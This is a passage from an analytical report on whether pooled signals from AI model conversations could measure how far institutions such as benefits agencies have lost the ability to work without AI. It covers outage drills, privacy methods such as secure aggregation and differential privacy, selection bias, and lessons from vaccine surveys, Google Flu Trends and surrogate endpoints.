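An office could have all five problems at once. Knowing which one is largest would still be useful, because better forms won't help caseworkers who can't judge a claim, and retraining wastes money if caseworkers are only waiting for the AI to come back.

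### Hours, months and people trained with AI

The outages in Wu's registry lasted 3.6 hours on average. An institution might lose AI for much longer if a provider went bankrupt, a court banned a product, or a government cut off another country's access. Results from a few hours could overstate or understate the effects of a longer loss.

Suppose two agencies each receive 1,000 claims a week and can decide only 400 in their first week without AI. In the first agency, people relearn the work and decide 100 more claims each week than the week before, until they reach 1,000. Its backlog peaks at 2,100 claims after six weeks. The second agency stays at 400 a week, and its backlog reaches 7,200 after 12 weeks and continues to grow. Both backlogs are 600 claims after the first week, so a one-week outage would not show which agency can recover.

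An agency that performs well during a one-day AI outage could still perform badly during a month-long one. Its most experienced adjudicators might handle every urgent claim on the first day, but they can't work 14 hours a day indefinitely, and nobody would be training their replacements. A month-long outage is also more likely to include rare cases, since an unusual claim that arrives about once every two months is unlikely to come up on any given day.

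None of these studies shows what happens to an institution where most people learned their jobs with AI. The support agents in the outage comparison had worked without AI before, and Italy's programmers had used ChatGPT for at most a few months. The student in South Korea who had never done her assignments alone is closer to the future people worry about, but she is one person. An institution that copes well with outages today may be relying on people who trained before AI arrived.

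### Testing an institution on purpose

Institutions can test their fallback capacity before an AI provider fails. Many hospitals already practise for losing their electronic records. Staff switch to paper forms and printed medication lists, then enter everything into the system when it comes back. These drills mainly test whether people can find and use a backup procedure. A test of fallback capacity also has to check whether they can make the judgements they usually leave to the AI.

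A benefits agency testing how well it works without AI needs a limit on acceptable disruption, because without one it could call almost any result a success. Financial regulation offers a model. UK regulators require banks and insurers to identify their important services, set the maximum tolerable disruption to each, and show that they can stay within those limits in severe but plausible circumstances. The agency could set a similar limit, such as deciding every urgent claim within ten days and making no more errors than its quarterly audits usually find.

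Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a broader test. Their report for RAND, a US research organisation, models decisions using "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a matter together. A caseworker and her supervisor form one if they can approve a claim between them. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how small these groups become and how many of their members are human. They also recommend that organisations benchmark their "reversibility capacity", their ability to restore human decision-making if AI took over too much of it. This would require them to maintain human expertise, institutional knowledge and ways for people to deliberate.

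The second recommendation matters more for fallback capacity. When a caseworker signs every decision, every decisive coalition includes a human, even if she can no longer judge a draft.

A proper drill for an unemployment agency might take a month. An outside body would switch off AI in a few randomly chosen offices, while the others carried on as usual for comparison. The drill would also have to remove less obvious uses of AI, such as searching the policy manual or checking decisions for errors. To protect claimants, experienced auditors could review decisions before they went out, but the agency should record the errors the auditors caught.

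The work should cover more than routine claims, because a short outage is unlikely to show whether staff can handle exceptions, change procedures or train new people. The organisers could add some difficult closed cases for which they already know the right answer. They could also announce a fictional change in the law and see whether staff can revise the forms and procedures in time, and ask an adjudicator to teach a recruit to decide one kind of claim.

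The results should include a count of unfinished claims, because staff could otherwise protect their accuracy by leaving the hard ones until the AI returned. They should also separate veteran staff from people who learned the job with AI. The results would show what the agency can do without AI, and could also be used to check an indicator built from conversations.

The drill shouldn't let staff switch to another company's assistant, because both may fail at the same time. In Wu's registry, 27 percent of disruptions with a known cause came from problems at the cloud companies that the AI providers depended on. This figure is uncertain because most providers' reports don't give a cause. A drill in one agency can't show what would happen if every agency lost AI at once and none had staff to lend.

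Managers have an incentive to make drills easy. They may hold them in a quiet month, warn everyone in advance or put their best people on duty. An agency that did all three would learn how well it performs under favourable conditions, but it might perform far worse in a recession with thousands of new claims.

Drills also change what they measure, because staff who decide claims by hand for a month every year get back some of the practice they lose by using the assistant. This helps the agency, but the drill results wouldn't apply to agencies that never hold drills. To find out how those agencies would cope, someone would have to test them before their staff had practised.

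## How could many assistants pool signals without exposing users?

A month-long drill is expensive and covers only a few offices. Counting signs of deskilling in conversations would be far cheaper. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) estimate that AI models can sort and summarise 100,000 conversations for about $49.

The assistants can't do this counting themselves, because an assistant in one conversation normally has no channel to assistants in other conversations. The one drafting a caseworker's decision can read what she has typed, and perhaps notes from her earlier chats, but it has no information about the colleague at the next desk who has also stopped correcting drafts. Their provider has both records, so pooling is something providers do. It would take five steps:

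1. **Classify.** A model reads each conversation and answers a question that every provider words the same way, such as whether the user asked for a whole decision without giving any reasoning. "No sign" has to be one of the possible answers, because a model that must name a problem will find one.
2. **Count.** The provider counts users rather than conversations. Suppose one of ten users has 91 conversations that all show the sign, and the other nine have one conversation each without it. The sign then appears in 91 percent of conversations but only 10 percent of users.
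3. **Protect.** The provider removes or blurs anything that could reveal an individual's answer.
4. **Combine.** Someone adds up the providers' counts.
5. **Publish.** The result comes out with the definition, the number of users and the classifier's error rates.

The result can depend on whether providers combine their counts before or after dropping small groups. Suppose 160 air-accident investigators are spread evenly over four providers, 40 each. If each provider first drops groups smaller than 50, the pooled data will include none of the investigators. If the providers combine their counts first, the group of 160 is large enough to keep.

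### Clio and minimum group sizes

The study of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations used Clio, a tool Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. A small model reads each conversation and answers the researchers' questions about it. Clio tallies the answers to questions that have a fixed set of options. For open-ended questions, it groups similar answers, and a larger model writes a short description of each group. Analysts normally see only the tallies and descriptions.

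Clio has four layers of protection. The first model has instructions to leave private details out of its answers. Clio then drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. The model that describes the remaining groups must also omit private details, and a last model removes any group whose description still contains them. Tamkin and colleagues checked these layers on 5,000 conversations. About 10 percent of the original conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. These figures come from another model's ratings, which were right 98 percent of the time on test cases with known answers.

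Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only aggregates. The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced. A deskilling signal would measure similar behaviour, so a tool like this could probably produce one.

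Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the researchers couldn't identify any users, but they did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes "substantially". In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio and found that such layered protections can still leak private details. They dispute that the Imperial audit rules this out.

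Higher minimum group sizes protect users better, but they exclude small groups that an institution may depend on. Clio treats anything that identifies a 15-person business as private, so it wouldn't report on one office's ten adjudicators.

Counts from large groups can also expose individuals. Suppose a provider reports every month how many of an agency's 80 adjudicators show a sign of deskilling. One of the adjudicators retires in March, and the count falls from 31 to 30. Both months' groups would meet a minimum size of 50, but her colleagues now have good reason to suspect that she was one of the 31.

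### Adding up masked totals

Secure aggregation lets several parties calculate a total without revealing what each of them contributed. Suppose three providers have 300, 500 and 200 users who show the sign. Each pair of providers agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts:

| Provider | True count | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | + 742 + 655 | 1,697 |
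| B | 500 | − 742 + 118 | −124 |
| C | 200 | − 118 − 655 | −573 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The masks cancel, so whoever adds up the three messages gets 1,000 but can't work out any provider's count. Real systems use much larger random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so the messages reveal nothing about the size of the counts. The same method can work between users' devices instead of between companies.

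Secure aggregation hides each contribution but reveals the total, so if a total covers only two specialists and comes to two, anyone who sees it knows that both show the sign. Hiding the contributions also makes errors harder to find. A provider with a faulty classifier could send double the correct count, and the organisation adding up the messages would have no way to notice.

### Adding noise

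Differential privacy limits what the published figure itself can reveal about any one person. It requires any result to be nearly as likely with one person's data as without it, and the privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), sets how near. At an ε of 1, adding, removing or changing one person's data can make a result at most e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely. Tamkin and colleagues didn't use this method because it is hard to apply to rich written descriptions. *Urania* (2025) reports an attempt to produce such descriptions with a formal privacy guarantee, but a deskilling indicator needs only a yes or no for each user, and simple methods exist for that.

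One method is randomised response, in which the software reports each user's true answer with probability 0.73 and the opposite answer with probability 0.27. Since 0.73 ÷ 0.27 is about 2.7, this gives an ε of 1. If 10 percent of users show the sign, someone who sees a "yes" next to a caseworker's name should raise their estimate of the chance that she shows it from 10 percent to only 23 percent.

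The earlier correction for an unreliable deskilling signal can still recover the group's true share, using a false-alarm rate of 0.27 and a detection rate of 0.73. Here the provider chose these error rates, so they can't drift.

Protecting users this way makes the estimate less precise. The table gives the standard error in percentage points, assuming that half the users show the sign and that each group is a random sample from a larger population. In the last column, the provider counts the true answers and adds random noise only to the total, again with an ε of 1. That noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people, whatever the group's size.

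| Users in the group | No protection | Randomised response | Noise added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 16 | 34 | 21 |

Randomised response reduces precision here about as much as losing nearly four-fifths of the users would. A million users still provide plenty of data, but 200 specialists provide only as much as 43 would without randomisation. Correcting for the classifier's own errors increases the uncertainty further, because it means dividing by the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. That gap was 0.3 in the earlier example, so an error of 7.7 percentage points becomes one of roughly 25. If the estimate for the 200 specialists were 10 percent deskilled, the true share could be anything from none to about 60 percent.

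Protecting privacy therefore adds little error to estimates for the public at large and the most to estimates for small groups of specialists. How much it adds for those groups depends on whom the users have to trust. With randomised response on a user's own device, nobody else receives her true answer. But the provider of an online assistant already has her conversations and could classify them again without the noise, so randomising each answer protects her only from whoever receives the data from the provider. Adding noise to the total instead also protects her from those recipients, and the extra error is negligible for 200 specialists but not for one office's ten adjudicators. If the agency needs three adjudicators who can work without AI, an error of one or two people may determine whether it appears to have enough.

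Publishing repeatedly weakens both methods. Suppose the software draws a new random answer for the caseworker every month and someone sees a year of them. If nine of the twelve are "yes", that person's estimate should rise from 10 to about 98 percent. The software could avoid this by repeating its first answer every month, but then her reports would never show a change.

### Following people over time

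Deskilling is a decline within one person, so an indicator has to measure how each user changes over time. That requires linking her record this year to her record last year, which anonymisation is meant to prevent.

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, put draft guidance on anonymisation out for consultation. According to McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, the draft has three criteria for anonymous data: it must not single out an individual, support a specific and meaningful conclusion about them, or be linkable to another dataset about the same person. A file that let researchers follow each caseworker from 2026 to 2028 would fail the third criterion.

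A provider could still link each person's records over time and publish only the number of people who changed. That number might well be anonymous, but the provider would have to keep identifiable records for years to produce it. Anthropic currently avoids such linking. Each of the pilot studies drew a fresh random sample, and Anthropic would revisit its privacy assumptions if it supported research that followed people over time.

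Without linking each user's records across years, researchers can only use repeated cross-sections, which compare a new sample of users each year. These can show a decline in skill where there is none. Suppose 200 of an assistant's 1,000 users show the sign in the first year. By the next year, 1,000 new users have joined, and 600 of them show it. The share rises from 20 to 40 percent, even though nobody has lost the skill. Some of the newcomers may never have acquired it.

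A provider could compare a sample of users who joined in 2025 with a later sample of users who joined that same year. It would need to keep only a joining date with each answer. Newcomers would no longer distort the result, but departures still could, because the remaining users would appear to have declined if the most skilled ones left.

A consenting panel avoids this problem. Volunteers agree to let researchers link their records and to take occasional tests without AI, as Fan proposes. A panel can also be much smaller than a survey that draws a new sample each year. Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and people's scores in successive years have a correlation of 0.8. To measure the average change with a standard error of one point, researchers would need 90 people in a panel, or 450 new people each year.

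Anthropic already does something similar with interviews. If people join more than one of its interview studies, it may analyse their answers together to see how their views change, and combine them with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. Interviews record opinions rather than ability, but people could consent to skill tests on similar terms.

The two designs work best together because a panel can show whether individuals are getting worse and how often the conversational signal is wrong, while large cross-sections can show how common the signal is. However, panel volunteers may differ from other users, and some will drop out.

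### Pooling between companies

Counts from one provider miss what people do with other providers' assistants. If a caseworker drafts decisions with one company's assistant and checks them with another's, each company sees only part of her AI use. If she switches providers, her old one might wrongly conclude that she stopped using its assistant because she had regained her skills.

Adding the counts together overcounts people who use several assistants. Suppose that among 1,000 people, 200 use two assistants and 60 percent of them show the sign, while the other 800 use one assistant and 20 percent of them show it. The true share is 28 percent, but the pooled figure is 33 percent. Removing the duplicates means matching people between companies, for example by email address, which again links their records. Cryptographic methods can count the overlap without revealing who is in it, but they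 miss people who use different addresses at work and at home. Asking a panel which assistants they use would be simpler.

The most important gap is in data on workplace use. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their published results, as did Anthropic's 2026 pilot. If the caseworker's agency has a business account, she is missing from both. Providers also have no record of how organisations use models run on their own computers. A pooled indicator built from consumer accounts would therefore reveal least about the hospitals, agencies and firms whose capacity is in question.

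Providers also classify conversations differently. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares three companies' studies, all of which used O*NET, a US database of occupations. Anthropic sorted about a million conversations into its own groupings of O*NET's tasks. Microsoft matched 200,000 conversations to O*NET's broader "intermediate work activities". OpenAI matched about a million to the same activities but reported the results in even broader categories. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that such reports also cover different populations, products and time periods.

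Even if providers asked the same question, their counts wouldn't be comparable if their classifiers had different error rates. In the earlier example, a provider with a 30 percent false-alarm rate flagged 33 percent of its users. A second provider with a 20 percent rate would flag 24 percent, even if the same share had lost the skill. Providers would have to test their classifiers on the same conversations, which should resemble real work. In Anthropic's pilot, the outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that skews towards casual and creative use. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when the researchers applied them to Claude conversations.

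Tamkin and colleagues mention that companies also face competitive pressure not to release such data, because rivals could learn about a provider's users from it. Competition law is another obstacle, because authorities worry that rivals who exchange recent, detailed figures about their customers can more easily avoid competing. The usual precautions are to use older, aggregated figures and have an independent body collect them. Secure aggregation would help because neither the collector nor the other companies would see any one company's count.

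Rivals pool information when they have a strong enough shared interest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information about attempts to copy their models through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Copying threatens all three, but they may be less willing to share evidence that their customers are losing skills, because it could embarrass them.

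### What providers share now

As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft publish statistics on how people use their assistants, but outsiders can rarely check them. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes Anka Reuel of Stanford as saying there is "no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyses real conversations. Anthropic's pilot is a step towards independent research, but it was slow and costly to run, partly because staff reviewed every group description before sharing it.

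Governments have begun to collect data from several companies. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) includes a joint statement in which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft agree to share insights about AI use across the economy. The government argues that "any single platform sees only a partial picture". In the United States, the US Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* lists 41 founding partners that have committed to share data and insights. They include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, but not Anthropic. A Labor Department official quoted in CDO Magazine's *Labor Department to Launch AI Workforce Hub With New Economic Data Insights* (2026) said that many of these companies had never shared data in this way.

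These arrangements mainly cover jobs, productivity and the spread of AI. The US hub plans to study changes in the demand for skills, which is different from whether people still have them. But the working relationships could make it easier to add a deskilling measure later.

Governments have records that companies lack. HeadTopics' *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records* reports that the institute's chair, economist Simon Johnson, wants to combine data from AI companies with tax records and the business register. The combined data could show which occupations and industries the users come from, and so how widely a result applies.

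Giving the pooled data to the government would also make people easier to identify. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?* explains that, under the EDPB's draft, whether data is identifiable can depend on who receives it. A table of users by occupation, town and age might be anonymous to a university but not to an office that can compare it with everyone's tax returns. The government also employs some of the people it could identify, such as caseworkers. A statistics office or university that receives only protected totals, and may not pass on anything about individuals, seems a safer holder than a department that runs the agencies under study.

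### Monitoring people's competence

Even with these protections, the provider would be assessing people's competence when they had only asked for help with a task, as the caseworker did with her draft. Her employer, a licensing board or an insurer might want the result, and in the earlier example such a flag would be wrong more than four times out of five. If people suspect that basic questions count against them, they may stop asking, which would harm their work while making the signal appear to improve.

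Clio shows why promises about aggregates may not reassure caseworkers. When Anthropic uses it to find people who break its rules, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. There are good reasons to do this for organised spam, but it means that caseworkers' privacy depends on a policy the provider could change. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find such a system invasive and lose trust.

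Aggregates can also harm people without identifying anyone. If a provider announced that a third of a state's adjudicators could no longer decide claims alone, claimants might distrust all of them, including those who still could. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because the announcement would be much the same with or without any one adjudicator's data.

One reply is to limit what the data is used for. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that, outside enforcement work, Clio never analyses a specific individual's or customer's behaviour. A provider could make a similar commitment for a deskilling signal, delete each person's answer after counting it, and let outsiders check that it does. Laws or contracts could forbid employers, insurers and licensing boards from asking for individual results. These limits are worth having, but someone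 has to enforce them.

Consent is the stronger reply, provided that users give it separately from the terms they accept to use the assistant. It is hard to give freely at work, since a caseworker may be afraid to refuse if her manager asks her to join a panel. An outside research body could recruit the volunteers instead and never tell the agency who they are. An agency that tests its own specialists directly can at least tell them what the test is for and offer practice to anyone who does badly.

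## Would a pooled signal measure institutional capacity?

Suppose the providers solve these problems. Users agree to take part, every provider asks the same questions, and an independent body publishes a pooled indicator, a statistic that combines signals from many assistants without identifying anyone. The body might report that 32 percent of caseworkers who use AI now ask for whole decisions without giving any reasoning, up from 30 percent the year before.

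Pooling makes such a small change detectable. If a provider has 100 caseworkers among its users each year, the standard error of the change is about 6.5 percentage points, so the provider can't distinguish a two-point rise from chance. With 10,000 a year, the standard error is about 0.65 points, and chance alone is unlikely to produce a two-point rise.

Pooling also helps when users move between providers. If people who have stopped reasoning for themselves tend to switch to one company's assistant, that company will see the sign become more common while its rivals see it become rarer. Only the combined figure shows whether it has changed overall.

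Pooling reduces only random error, however. It doesn't correct a drifting classifier, and it still leaves out everyone who doesn't use an assistant.

### What 50 million users are worth

Selection bias is the error that arises because the people in a sample differ systematically from those outside it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of any sample's average, whether or not the sample is random:

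error = r × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the trait across the population, and r is the correlation between being in the sample and having the trait. In a large random sample, r is very close to zero.

Suppose a country has 100 million workers, 10 million of whom have lost a skill, and the pool covers 50 million workers. If r is 0.02, the pool includes 53 percent of the workers who have lost the skill and 49.7 percent of the rest. The square root is 1 because the pool covers half the workers, and σ is 0.3 because 10 percent of all workers have lost the skill. The error is then 0.02 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.006, so the pooled estimate is 10.6 percent instead of 10 percent.

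A random sample of only 2,500 people would be about as accurate. Meng calls this the effective sample size, and it is approximately

f ÷ (1 − f) ÷ r² = 0.5 ÷ 0.5 ÷ 0.0004 = 2,500

An error of 0.6 percentage points is harmless for most purposes, but anyone who treated the 50 million users as a random sample would report a standard error of 0.004 points, and the actual error is about 140 times that. They also couldn't tell from the pool that r is 0.02 rather than 0.2. If r were 0.2, the error would be 6 points and the effective sample would be 25 people. Meng explains that a sample contains no direct information about r, because r depends on how people in the sample differ from people outside it.

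We have reason to expect a much larger r for deskilling. If all 10 million people lost their skill by using AI, and the pool covers every AI user, it will show a rate of 20 percent instead of the true 10. Then r is 0.33, and the data from 50 million users are about as accurate as a random sample of nine people. This error is easy to correct if we know that half of all workers use AI and that nobody else has lost the skill. It's harder to correct if the pool also lacks business accounts, because it then misses some of the people most likely to have lost skills at work. This second omission lowers the figure, and we can't tell from the pool whether it outweighs the effect of leaving out non-users.

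Adding providers helps, though less than the number of extra users suggests. If the pool grew from 50 to 80 million people and r stayed at 0.02, the error would halve, and the pool would be as accurate as a random sample of 10,000 people. The extra 30 million users would add as much information as 7,500 randomly chosen people. Meng advises anyone who combines sources to give small, high-quality samples far more weight than their size suggests. For deskilling, this advice favours a panel of workers who take tests without AI, provided the researchers recruit the panel well.

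The formula also assumes that the trait is measured correctly in each person sampled. Deskilling signals are often wrong, so their false alarms and misses would add to the uncertainty.

### The surveys that overstated vaccination

Researchers can rarely check a large sample against the true figure, but they could for COVID-19 vaccination in the United States because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with these counts. One recruited people through Facebook and got about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's survey got about 75,000 every two weeks, and a panel run by the polling company Ipsos for the news site Axios got about 1,000 a week.

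By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overstated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau's survey overstated it by 14. The small panel was off by about 4 points, and its margins of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

Meng's formula shows how a slight bias can do this. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) report in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* that r for the Facebook survey was typically only about 0.008. But the survey reached about one US adult in a thousand each week, and with f that small, a correlation of 0.008 leaves an effective sample of about 16.

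Weighting, which means counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily, didn't solve the problem. The Census Bureau weighted its survey responses by education, race, age and sex and still overstated vaccination by 14 points. When Bradley and colleagues applied the Facebook survey's main weights, for age and gender, to the small panel, it overstated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time. The panel had recruited people by post and given internet access to those who lacked it. A comparable panel for deskilling would recruit from staff lists and include caseworkers who never use AI.

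Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the CDC's figure.

### Levels, trends and rankings

The Facebook survey's designers didn't accept that it had failed. In *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), they responded to an early version of the criticism by saying that they had built the survey to detect changes and compare places. A biased survey can do both if the bias stays about the same.

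Later evidence partly supports them. Yang and colleagues found that the survey's typical effective sample size in the United States was 15 for estimating the level of vaccination and 10,113 for estimating the week-to-week change. In India, where the survey typically overstated vaccination by 39 points, the figures were 2 and 1,922. A pooled deskilling indicator might likewise be poor at showing how many people have lost a skill but better at showing whether the number is rising.

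However, Bradley and colleagues found that the survey also exaggerated the trend, with an error that grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 17 in May. The two results are compatible because small weekly errors can add up. Yang and colleagues put the typical error in the weekly change at 0.7 points, which would total about 9 points over their 14-week study if every error went in the same direction.

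That error was small compared with the change in vaccination, which rose by tens of percentage points within a few months. Deskilling is probably much slower. If the true share of deskilled caseworkers rises by two points a year, a bias that grows by two points a year will make the trend look twice as steep as it is, and a bias that falls by two points a year will hide it.

Rankings have a similar weakness. In late March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's (1 would be a perfect match). By May, it was 0.78. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that the states were hard to rank in March because most adults weren't yet eligible and the rates were all low. In their simulation, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match the survey's accuracy in March. A deskilling indicator could probably distinguish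 agencies whose skills differ a lot, but not a hundred agencies with similar skills.

Comparing agencies also requires their figures to be biased in similar ways. If one agency's staff use personal accounts and another's use a business account that the pool excludes, the difference between the agencies' figures may be a poor measure of the difference in their staff's skills.

### Google Flu Trends

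Google Flu Trends is an even closer parallel because it inferred a hidden condition from what people typed. From 2008, Google used searches to estimate how many visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes the search data as anonymised and aggregated, and reports that its estimates correlated strongly with official figures.

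To build Google Flu Trends, Google tested the 50 million most common searches against several years of official data and kept the 45 that matched best. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the system's estimates with doctors' reports over ten flu seasons. During the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, the system registered only about 3 percent of the extra illness that doctors reported nationally. Google revised it that autumn. In the 2012–13 season, the new version overstated the extra illness by a factor of 2.68, and its estimates crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks too early.

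In both cases, the estimates still rose and fell with the official figures. The national R², which measures how closely two series move together and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.91 during the wave the system missed and 0.90 in the season it exaggerated. A series that is always 3 percent of the correct size can still have a perfect R². A deskilling indicator could match the pattern of drill results just as closely and still not show how much capacity an agency had lost.

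The search data still had some value. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) corrected the estimates each week using recent official figures, which reduced the mean squared error by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than the preliminary official figures available to health agencies at the time. Google had already ended the service in 2015. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), who had criticised Google Flu Trends, wrote in a reply called *Twitter* that not every big-data project shares its problems.

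Several of Google Flu Trends' failures would probably recur in a deskilling indicator. Google kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which could increase flu searches even when flu had not become more common. AI providers change their assistants at least as much. News stories about flu may also have prompted healthy people to search for symptoms, and stories about deskilling could similarly prompt capable people to tell an assistant that they are losing their skills.

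The system's failure during the pandemic is the most worrying precedent. Google had fitted it to ordinary winters, and it failed when a new strain arrived in spring. A deskilling indicator fitted to outages of a few hours could similarly fail to predict which agencies can cope with a month-long outage.

Errors in a pooled deskilling signal would be much harder to correct than errors in a flu indicator. Nearly 3,000 healthcare providers report flu-like illness to the CDC, which publishes new figures every week during the flu season. No one publishes a weekly figure for what agencies can do without AI. With annual drills, a badly wrong indicator could go uncorrected for a year, and without drills, the error might go unnoticed.

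### Counting users or counting functions

Even a perfectly accurate count of deskilled users would not measure institutional capacity, which is the ability to carry out functions such as deciding disputed claims or changing the payment software. *Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard meant to monitor AI's growing influence on the economy, culture and the state. That influence is not a measure of institutional capacity either, because an institution can use AI heavily without losing capacity.

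The table uses an imaginary agency to show how a count of users can mislead. It assumes that the sign always detects lost skill correctly.

| Role | Users | Show the sign in year 1 | Show the sign in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine caseworkers | 200 | 40 (20%) | 20 (10%) |
| Adjudicators of disputed claims | 20 | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) |
| Payment-software staff | 4 | 0 (0%) | 4 (100%) |
| All users | 224 | 42 (19%) | 26 (12%) |

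The share of users with the sign falls from 19 to 12 percent, an apparent improvement, while the agency loses its last employee who could change the payment software without AI.

Giving each role equal weight would correct the direction of the trend, because the average of the three percentages rises from 10 to 40. But an average of 40 could also mean that 40 percent of people in each role had lost the skill. That would leave 12 capable adjudicators and two people who could change the software, and the agency might still cope well. In any weighted average, strength in one function can mask the loss of another, so it would be better to report each function separately and count how many have fallen below the minimum they need.

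Providers don't know those minimums, and they often can't tell which users fill a critical role, so agencies would have to supply both.

Agencies would also have to report turnover, including whether the people who left still had the skill. Suppose three of an agency's ten adjudicators have lost the skill. Over the next year, two of those three leave, along with three of the seven who still have it, and the agency replaces nobody. The share who have lost the skill falls from 30 to 20 percent, while the number who can still do the work falls from seven to four.

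Institutional capacity also depends on records and spare staff. A usable manual or an agreement to borrow staff can make up for lost skills, but a provider can't see either in its users' conversations.

### When the indicator becomes a target

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure."

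Suppose a state tells its agencies that no more than 10 percent of adjudicators may ask an assistant for a whole decision without giving any reasoning. A manager could give everyone a standard paragraph of reasoning to paste in before each request. The measured share might then fall from 35 to 8 percent within a month, even though adjudicators were deciding no more claims without AI than before. Staff could also move their most dependent work to personal accounts that the pool doesn't connect with the agency.

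Product design raises the same problem. A provider could have its assistant ask for the caseworker's own view before drafting anything. If this makes her think about the claim, it might preserve her skill, and the fall in the signal would be accurate. But if she learns to type "looks fine", the signal falls and her skill doesn't recover. The provider's figures might be the same in both cases.

Providers would probably prefer a reassuring figure, since evidence that their products weaken customers could reduce sales or lead to regulation. Someone has to decide how much reasoning a user must give, how long a pattern has to last and which users to exclude, and several answers to each question may be defensible. A company could try them all and publish the result that made its product look best, without falsifying anything.

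A provider may publish bad news, as Anthropic did when it reported that potentially disempowering conversations had become more common among those that users rated. But one company's openness about one study is a weak basis for an indicator that governments might rely on for decades. An independent body should choose the definitions and announce any changes in advance. It should also prevent the results from being used to set bonuses and budgets or compile league tables for as long as possible, because these uses would give agencies a reason to manipulate the signal.

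### A lesson from drug trials

Medical researchers have long used proxies of this kind, called surrogate endpoints. A trial measures a surrogate endpoint in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. This can save years, because blood pressure changes long before enough people have strokes to compare two treatments.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that improving a surrogate measure doesn't always improve the outcome it predicts. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In the trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased the risk of death.

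In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate must both predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it. Few surrogates can pass this strict test. Later researchers have often used a more practical one, comparing many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

Showing that agencies with fewer signs of deskilling do better in drills would therefore not be enough. Well-funded agencies might have both fewer signs and better drill results, because they can afford more staff and better training. The signal would then help identify weak agencies, but an agency might gain nothing by reducing the signs.

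A stricter test is whether a change in the signal predicts a change in what the agency can do. The signal would fail this test in the case of the manager's standard paragraph, which makes the sign rarer without improving the drill result. It would be much more credible if weekly practice without AI reduced the signs and improved the drill result by a similar amount in many agencies. Even then, the signal might predict the effect of practice but not the effect of a new kind of assistant, just as a surrogate that works for one class of drugs can fail for another.

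### A study that could validate the signal

A proper validation study would compare signals from each role with the results of later drills without AI. Suppose that 250 benefits offices agree to take part. The study could work as follows:

1. An independent body lists each office's important functions and decides what counts as failing a drill in each one.
2. For three months, providers report the signal for each role in each office. The staff must consent, because the noise that protects privacy would make the figures for a team of ten almost useless.
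3. Six months later, every office goes through a month-long drill. The people who assess it don't know the signals.
4. Researchers use 50 of the offices to set their thresholds. They might predict, for example, that an office will fail on disputed claims if more than 40 percent of its adjudicators show the sign. They register these thresholds before anyone gives them the other 200 offices' results.
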